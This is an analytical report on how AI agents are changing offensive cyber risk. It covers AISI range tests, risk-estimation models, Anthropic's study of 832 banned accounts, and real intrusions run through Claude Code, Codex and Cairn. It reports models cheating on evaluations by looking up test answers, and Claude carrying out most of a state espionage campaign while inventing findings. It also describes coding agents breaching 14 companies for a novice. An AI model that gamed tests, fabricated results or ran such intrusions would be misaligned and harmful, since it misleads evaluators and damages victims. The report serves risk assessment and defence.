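In both experiments on novices, a person had to carry out the attack. When an agent carries it out instead, researchers don't need to recruit participants. During 2026, researchers went from testing agents on exercises that beginners had attempted to testing them on a well-protected company network. These tests show what an agent can do under particular conditions, but estimating the harm that might follow also requires assumptions about how many people would use such an agent, how often and against whom.

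### RAND's challenges repeated with agents

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each challenge from RAND's human trial in under an hour, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Model fees totaled less than $20. The researchers' requests contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. In the human trial, almost nobody finished the harder chains in eight hours, even with a chatbot.

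The retest shows that an agent can now do the work that participants in RAND's trial struggled with, so their failures are no longer a reason to expect other novices to fail. When RAND published the trial in May 2026, readers could have taken the mostly non-significant uplift as a sign that AI did not make beginners much more capable.

The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they ran the tools instead of giving advice. Testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would show how much each change contributed to the gain. If nearly all of it comes from running the tools, a company deciding what to restrict could keep giving security advice to everyone and limit only the agents.

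In the retest, researchers set up the agent, wrote the requests and noticed when a program had hung, so it did not test novices, who would have to do all of this alone. Suppose 70% of novices install the agent, 90% of those write a usable request, and 90% of those recognise when it is stuck. If the agent never failed, about 57% would succeed. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how novices could make many mistakes and still do far better than the trial's participants did on the harder chains. Sperisen and colleagues add that installation is becoming less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can help with it.

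The gap between solving a challenge and committing a crime is wider. Each challenge had a solution and an undefended target, whereas a criminal has to find a victim whose systems are weak enough and may have to avoid being noticed. Sperisen and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible, since an unpatched system with nobody watching it is much like one of the challenges.

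In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that only partly repair a system after a break-in. It also affects the measurement, because the model did not solve the whole challenge itself. Giving every run a fresh copy of the target would avoid this.

### Longer attacks on simulated networks

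The retest suggests that capture-the-flag challenges are becoming too easy to show differences between strong models. AISI had anticipated this. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that such challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real intruder would face. AISI therefore began to build its own cyber ranges.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two tests, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the industrial system, the newest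 models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about six hours, or 43% of that time, for the part that the agent completed. Counting steps can overstate an agent's progress when the remaining steps take longer. In this attack, an expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

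More computation also improved the results. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and AISI found a log-linear relationship:

average steps = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps. For example, a model that averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million would average 22 with a billion, if the pattern continued that far. Each extra six steps would cost ten times as much as the previous six, but the person running the agent would need only money, not more skill. AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off within the range it tested. A test with a low limit can therefore make a model seem less dangerous than it would be in the hands of somebody willing to pay.

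Newer models soon did better. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete the 32-step attack on the company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and that a later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed the industrial attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the company network attack. It succeeded in two of ten attempts according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but in three according to the Claude Mythos article.

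With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain a difference between three successes and six. Chance is less likely to explain the change since February, when no run had got past step 22. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent lost nothing by attacking noisily.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next major result came from a much better protected network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for models to find. They left this out of Zero Energy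 to test whether models could discover a way in by themselves, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

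If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, as it did in some earlier tests, it would probably have recorded no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and even the $50 run would have used about 22 million at the same price per token.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), Zero Energy's active defences included separate corporate, management and research areas, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. They also included automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines and tries to stop it.

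The network also had no person or AI system monitoring it as a whole or responding to incidents. AISI had turned off a group of Windows features that isolate sensitive data such as stored credentials, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and kept everything on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in a real company.

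The Zero Energy network lacked the old equipment and careless users that usually help an intruder, which made it harder to attack than many real networks. But it also had no response team, and even the fastest run would have given one more than five hours to notice something and disconnect a machine. In AISI's trial on its own cloud platform, an advanced detection system flagged some of an agent's more aggressive actions, which suggests that defenders would sometimes have had a warning.

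Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence that newer models have improved less at hiding than at attacking. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% for evading detection, up from 51%. Zero Energy tested evasion the least of these skills because nobody was watching the network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have.

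A mistake in the range also gave the models better access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Repeating the test with the mistake corrected would show how much it mattered. For now, the mistake makes the result weaker evidence that agents can defeat a correctly built network, but it is still good evidence about real networks, because their administrators make mistakes too. AEGIS had likewise found errors in Singapore's exercise network that nobody had planted.

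Twelve successes in twelve runs are also weaker evidence about other networks than the perfect record suggests. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, it would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A much lower rate is therefore unlikely, but only on this network. All twelve runs faced the same machines with the same accidental mistake, so evaluators can learn little from them about another company's network. They would learn more from one run on each of twelve different networks, but at five months per network that would take a lot of time.

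AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But AISI says better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

The NCSC responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The advice is sensible whether or not the range is realistic, because an agent that works for 15 hours at a cost of $168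 can start on a newly published flaw the same day, while many organisations take weeks to install the fix.

### Which stages hold attackers back

AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AI companies commonly use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a threshold does not measure risk. Without an estimate of the harm a model might cause, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce that harm or whether they are sufficient.

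In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind connected test results with real attacks by asking which parts of an attack are hard for people. They drew on records of past intrusions and more than 12,000 real instances in which people had used or tried to use AI in cyberattacks. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including deceptive emails, malicious software and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic.

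They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from an attacker. They used Mandiant's records of how real attacks had unfolded and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in historical cases. Evaluators could then test whether a model makes the bottleneck stages less demanding. The measures include how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much knowledge the user needs and how easily the model can repeat it on other targets.

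Suppose an attack takes 120 hours of skilled work: 100 to find a flaw, 10 to write deceptive emails and 10 to search the stolen files. A model that halves the time for the emails saves 5 hours, or 4% of the total, while one that halves the time for finding the flaw saves 50 hours, or 42%. A test of email writing could therefore show a large improvement that hardly reduces the total work.

Bottlenecks also move as models improve, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis. If AI cuts the search for a flaw from 100 hours to five, the whole attack takes 25 hours, and the two stages that once seemed unimportant account for 20 of them. Rodriguez and colleagues propose regularly measuring what a fixed set of typical attacks costs with current AI, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Evaluators would change the set when attackers change their methods.

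The 12,000 instances make the choice of attacks more realistic, but they are biased because what people tried to do with AI depends partly on what they thought it could do. If attackers in 2024 rarely asked a model to plan a whole intrusion, that was probably because models were bad at it, not because planning was easy without help. Records of past use are therefore a better guide to where AI already saves work than to where it will next remove an obstacle. The researchers' study of past intrusions and their interviews with experts partly compensate for this.

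Tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only 11 of 50 challenges, suggested at the time that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them operate at a larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. That conclusion is out of date for current models, but the distinction between expanding existing abilities and adding new ones is still useful for estimating risk.

### From four factors to expected damage

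The model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 goes further and estimates damage in money. It covers nine scenarios, such as a ransomware attack or the disruption of infrastructure by an attacker with a given level of skill. Each scenario combines four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues derive the chance of success from the steps of the attack, which they sort by ATT&CK tactic. They first use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimate how the factors change for attackers whose AI has a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards.

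The following numbers are invented, and show how the factors interact.

| Invented case | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI | 200 | 10 | 5% | £100,000 | £10 million |
| AI improves success only | 200 | 10 | 6% | £100,000 | £12 million |
| AI doubles the number of attackers | 400 | 10 | 5% | £100,000 | £20 million |
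| The same, but newcomers are less able | 400 | 10 | 4% | £100,000 | £16 million |

A rise in the chance of success from 5% to 6% adds £2 million to expected damage. In the last case, the original attackers still succeed 5% of the time and the newcomers only 3%. The average falls to 4%, but expected damage rises by £6 million. If the newcomers attacked smaller targets and caused half as much damage each time, they would still add £3 million.

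Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. The tactics with the largest estimated gains were getting into a network, running malicious code there, and disrupting or destroying systems or data.

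That last finding may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Most cyber benchmarks concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues complained in the same year that evaluators were neglecting reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access, all areas where they saw significant potential for AI. If a benchmark contains few tasks of one kind, experts who see only the score have little basis for estimating how much AI would help with such tasks.

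### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues relied on judgement to estimate how a benchmark score changes the number of attackers, because no data existed from which to calculate it. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants make estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess. A computer then drew many random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total damage, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

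The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no such limit. One expert may expect AI to increase the number of attackers by 10%, and another may expect a tenfold increase. The number of attackers can also matter more than the chance of success, as the invented example shows, so the experts were least certain about some of the most important inputs.

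Multiplying the estimates increases the uncertainty. Suppose each factor in the first row of the table probably lies between half and twice its estimated value. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total probably lies within a factor of about four, from £2.5 million to £40 million. If all four estimates are too low or too high together, as they might be when one expert generally underrates or overrates attackers, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, giving a range from about £0.6 million to £160 million.

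Comparisons are somewhat safer than totals. The damage with AI divided by the damage without it is

ratio = change in attackers × change in attempts × change in success × change in damage.

If the original figure for damage per success is three times too high, both totals are three times too high and their ratio stays the same. Errors in the estimated effect of AI do not cancel, and they are harder to check. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer the comparisons between scenarios only as a proof of concept.

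Recruiting human experts for all nine scenarios would have been slow, so Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts for the scenarios without them. In the scenario where both groups made estimates, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but estimated smaller increases in quantities and therefore less overall damage. Their estimates were also more certain, especially those about highly capable AI.

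Close agreement between simulated and human experts does not show that either group is right. Language models learn partly from what security experts have written, so they may repeat mistakes that are common among those experts. Simulated experts may also resemble each other far more than people would, which would make their range of estimates too narrow. One human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible ones. That kind of review can remove absurd numbers, but it would probably miss a plausible number that is three times too low.

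Simulated experts help show which assumptions matter most, because researchers can quickly ask them the same question in many ways. They are a poor substitute for data on how many people attack and how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing specific numbers will let critics say exactly where they disagree, and this is probably the model's main value for now.

### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

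A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Murray and colleagues estimated that the damage at saturation would be significantly higher than with the AI of 2025. But their method links damage to benchmark scores, so every model that solves all the tasks gets the same estimate, however much the models differ in other ways. The human experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, which makes the estimates least certain for the most capable models.

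Zero Energy is already close to this problem. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate no longer distinguishes them. They still differ in time and cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. These figures are also easier to use in a risk model than a score. An attacker with $4,290 could pay for ten median runs of GPT-6 Astra or about 25 of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the lower cost allows more attempts even if the chance of success stays the same.

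Scores can also be misleading before a benchmark is saturated. A low token limit makes them too low. Cheating makes them too high if evaluators miss it, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut has shown some resourcefulness, as OpenAI's models did when they looked for test answers at Hugging Face, but it may not have shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Either kind of error carries over into risk estimates based on the scores.

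Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would be harder to saturate, because defenders can change their methods as agents improve. They would also cost more, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so evaluators would have to use several teams or report how skilled their one team was.

### Defenders' gains

The nine-scenario model compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. Defenders are also using AI, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of attack alone leave out what defenders gain from it. In the invented example, AI raised the chance of success from 5% to 6% and expected damage from £10 million to £12 million. If AI also helped defenders enough to bring the chance down to 4%, expected damage would be £8 million, less than before anyone had AI. If the number of attackers doubled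 as well, it would be £16 million. Expected damage could therefore fall or rise with the same agent, depending on assumptions about defence and the number of attackers.

AI clearly helps defenders to find flaws, and did so cheaply in the British government trials. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the team behind the Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a repair protects an organisation only after somebody installs it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would therefore probably increase. An attacker who tries a faulty procedure usually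 loses only time, whereas a defender who lets an agent change a hospital's network may interrupt the hospital's work.

The record of actual attacks is still too short to settle the matter. Software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but on 3 November officials said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This suggests that the number of attempts is growing more than attackers' ability to do anything new.

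Both statements can be true. A count of AI-assisted attacks rises when existing attackers start to use AI, even if they would have attacked the same victims without it. To test a risk model, researchers would need the total number of attempts and successful intrusions, with and without AI, over a period long enough to compare with the model's predictions. They would also need to know how many of the attackers were new.

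## What 832 banned accounts show about attackers' use of AI

AI companies have some of the data that risk modellers lack, because criminals and spies use their models and the companies can examine the requests. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks, and a small minority used Claude inside networks they had already entered. The study covers real attackers, whom the volunteer trials could not recruit, but it can't show what those attackers would have done without AI.

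### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned during the year. Guru and colleagues selected them because Anthropic knew enough about what the users had done to identify their techniques.

For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures, and matched these to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK then in use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier set of 793 accounts, explains that some users had Claude write code for a technique while others had it carry out the technique. The number of observations therefore doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

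Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about the user |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could contribute to the harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

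Claude graded the users' skill, based on their requests and the tools they used. Anthropic's safety software and investigators assessed the impact.

Murray and colleagues multiplied the factors in their model of expected damage, so the total was zero if any factor was zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score because they want to notice someone who has built working malware even if there is no known victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means that a score of 60 doesn't represent twice the danger of a score of 30. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

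### Mostly preparation

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Nearly as many (64.7%) used it to disguise files or code, and about 55% used it to try to bypass or disable security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a breached network (lateral movement).

The figure for lateral movement may be low because attackers managed it without help, because the models were bad at it, or because few of the users got into a network at all. The records don't show which of these reasons apply, and the 12,000 instances of AI use that Google DeepMind collected have the same limitation.

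Attackers' use of AI inside networks grew slightly. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of Claude to find valid accounts in a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. This may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily.

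### Why a count of techniques no longer shows skill

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users in the study averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small, although security analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled and well-funded attacker, because somebody had to learn each technique or pay someone who knew it.

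Attackers' knowledge used to limit the range of techniques they could use, but a language model can supply what they don't know. One request may also bring in several techniques. Someone who asks for a program that collects files and avoids antivirus software might receive code that uses five techniques, even if they can't name any of them.

The true difference in ability is probably larger than the gap between 16 and 20 techniques, because the counts include only what people used Claude for. An expert might know 40 techniques and want help with 20, while a beginner needs help with all 16. The study also chose accounts with plenty of detail, which probably excluded many beginners who tried one or two things and gave up. It has no comparable figures from before language models, so the belief that the count used to separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones depends on investigators' experience.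 Even so, an analyst who sees 16 techniques can no longer assume that an experienced team is behind them.

Skill also had only a weak correlation (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Mistakes in Claude's grading could have lowered the correlation. For example, a novice whose agent issues expert commands may look like an expert.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

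The clearest example of what the count misses is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available security tools. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

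The campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study had a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Yet the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100.

It stood out because the attackers had built software around the model that let Claude work as an agent. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for an AI system linking them together. An attacker who asks for separate pieces of code over several months could use the same 30 techniques as one who runs agents against many targets at once, so counting techniques would not distinguish them.

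The account of how the attack worked is better evidence than the score of 100 that the campaign was unusually dangerous. The score is not independent evidence, because Anthropic published its scoring method seven months after disclosing the campaign, and the method's designers already knew which case worried them most.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, although they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

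Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and their behaviour never changes. In the first half, Anthropic identifies 400 low-risk and 200 medium-risk attackers, so 33% of its cases are medium risk. In the second half, it concentrates on serious misuse and identifies 300 low-risk and 380 medium-risk attackers, which raises the medium-risk share to 56%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did change its detection systems during the year, partly in response to the espionage campaign.

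The selection of accounts could have had a similar effect. An agent that works for hours leaves a longer record than a short conversation with a chatbot, so serious cases may have been more likely to have enough detail to be included.

A small change in the scores can also cause a large change in the share above a cutoff. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, a rise of only 0.58 standard deviations in the average would produce this result. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about six points out of 100. Verizon also reports that under 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier set were rated high or critical. If the final scoring was similar, nearly all of the rise was from low to medium.

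### No comparison with attackers who lacked AI

Calculating uplift requires knowing how often attackers succeed with AI and how often the same people would succeed without it. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the attacks succeeded, and everyone in the study used AI, so neither rate is known.

Suppose two people ask Claude for the same malicious program. Without AI, one could have downloaded an equivalent in ten minutes, and the other would have given up. AI made a large difference only to the second, but both would appear in the study as accounts that used Claude to develop malware.

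As a rough measure of what else was available, Verizon's researchers counted how many known malicious programs or hacking tools already used each technique for which people had used Claude. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most users were therefore getting help with things existing tools could already do, which makes a large gain in basic capability less likely. They may still have saved time, or obtained a version that suited their target better than anything they could download.

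The study also leaves out attackers Anthropic did not catch and those who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Careful attackers are probably harder to catch, so the group may overrepresent careless ones. The 832 accounts may also belong to fewer than 832 people, since someone whose account is closed can open another.

Other companies have published similar findings, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to Claude. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concludes that attackers use models mainly to speed up their existing work and rarely for new kinds of attack. But each company decides which cases to publish, so all three sets of reports could share the same bias.

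Some of the findings don't depend on a representative sample. If Guru and colleagues classified the activity correctly, 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement. Including accounts missing from the sample could only raise those numbers. The study therefore shows that attackers have used a commercial model at every stage of an intrusion, and it helps Anthropic decide which behaviour to monitor. It can't show what proportion of attackers use AI or how many intrusions happened because of it.

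Anthropic could get closer to an estimate by letting outside researchers examine a random sample of all the accounts it bans. The researchers could then find out how many of the attacks with identifiable victims succeeded.

### A breach that reached 200 customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a much larger theft in which AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies' cloud systems.

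The case shows how much damage a single intrusion can do. A tally of accounts would count it the same as an account whose user asked for a malicious program and never used it. In the model by Murray and colleagues, the case would affect the damage per success, which a count of techniques doesn't measure.

It is less clear how much of the damage was due to AI. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm caused by using AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth, but does not estimate what these attackers would have achieved without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Attacks through suppliers were also common, and 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report involved a third party. The attackers' speed, about one set of tokens a minute, does not prove that AI added to the harm, because an ordinary program could match it once somebody had found where the tokens were.

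The stronger argument for uplift is that AI can find the valuable data in a victim's systems. Anthropic says that operators in such attacks often don't understand the systems they have entered and rely on AI to locate that data. Doing so would previously have required an expert or many hours of study for each victim.

Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, points to a further consequence. A criminal who wants money has reason to attack when

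chance of success × expected payment > cost of the attempt.

AI could expose smaller companies to attack by making attempts cheaper, even if it never raised the chance of success. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour and succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker profits on average only if the victim is worth more than $200,000 to them. If agents reduce the cost to $1,000, that threshold falls to $10,000. An experiment that gives everyone the same target cannot detect this effect.

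Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were the most notable and novel. They are evidence of what some attackers can now do, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Breach records and criminal forums

Records from victims offer a partial check, because investigators collect them whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, with data from almost a hundred organisations. Its breach figures don't rely on Anthropic's accounts, although its section on attackers' use of AI does.

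Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network in the Anthropic data. Its share of breaches in Verizon's data stayed at 16%, the same as the year before. That share should have risen if AI had made phishing much more effective against organisations, although it would also stay constant if phishing and other attacks grew equally fast. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not have been enough to fool more victims, and adds that its data would miss fraud against individuals.

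Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of those techniques, and in the breach records it became the most common way into a network, at 31% of breaches. AI may have contributed, but so may slower repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The breach data also end five months before Anthropic's study does, so they miss most of the period in which the share of medium-risk accounts rose.

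Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) are more sceptical in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Beginners got little use from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were already available, and the people who did benefit were mostly skilled. The clearest changes were in scams and the running of fake accounts. They also warn that reports from security companies are not objective evidence, because the companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

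That conflicts with Anthropic's view that AI lets less skilled attackers work inside networks. But the two studies observed different people. Hughes and colleagues excluded government hackers and serious organised crime, and a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason not to discuss it on a forum. Their paper appeared in March 2026, three months before Sperisen and colleagues published their tests of agents.

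*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a later study published in November, still found little discussion of AI in the final stages of crime. It examined a fraud community on the underground forum Dread. AI was involved in only 8 of more than 1,000 events in the stages where criminals commit the fraud and extract the money. Most discussion of AI concerned tools and skills, much as most of Anthropic's banned users wanted help with preparation. But posts about AI in the community attracted no more attention than other posts, which suggests that members now saw it as ordinary. If so, they may increasingly use it without mentioning it.

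## Two intrusion campaigns run through AI agents

Anthropic's data on banned accounts cover what people asked a model to do, but seldom what happened to the victims. Two investigations from 2026 revealed more about what happened, because the intruders left their agents' records where outsiders could read them. In one case, an inexperienced man used ordinary coding agents to break into at least 14 companies. In the other, somebody used an open-source platform called Cairn to attack more than 1,200 websites and got into over 100 companies' sites.

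### An inexperienced intruder and 14 companies

OALABS (Open Analysis), a group of security researchers, made the first case public in June 2026 in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A friend of the group discovered that an intruder had taken over a server and was using it to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the machine, the friend downloaded the intruder's working files, which included records of more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents. He did most of the work with Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, and a little with OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. The records contained the intruder's requests, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

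He typed short, vague instructions and left the details to Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The agent looked for exposed services and possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. For each company it broke into, it also wrote a report like the one a penetration tester gives a client, with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. OALABS remarks that often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report". The two agents blocked only ten requests, mostly when he asked how to profit from the data.

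The researchers judged his skill from what he typed and from his mistakes. He ran his agents on someone else's machine, so its owner could copy everything. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and education. Later, while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent.

The attacker's short requests are fairly weak evidence of inexperience, because an expert who trusts an agent also has little reason to type more. His mistakes are better evidence, though they mostly show carelessness about staying hidden rather than an inability to break in. His response when an agent got stuck would be better evidence still, because regularly diagnosing the problem himself would show that he knew more than his requests suggest. OALABS could not test his skill the way a trial can test its volunteers, but "low-skilled" is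 still the most likely reading of the records.

The intruder's victims included the 14 companies and a software developer. In February 2026 he copied the developer's entire Claude installation, which he then kept using. The intruder's files held other stolen installations, so other people may have been paying for much of his AI use. He took data and passwords from the companies, but nothing in the records confirms that he made any money.

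### Cairn's open control panels

Cairn coordinates several AI agents working on the same problem. The user gives it a starting point and a goal, and the agents post what they discover to a record they all share. A person can add hints.

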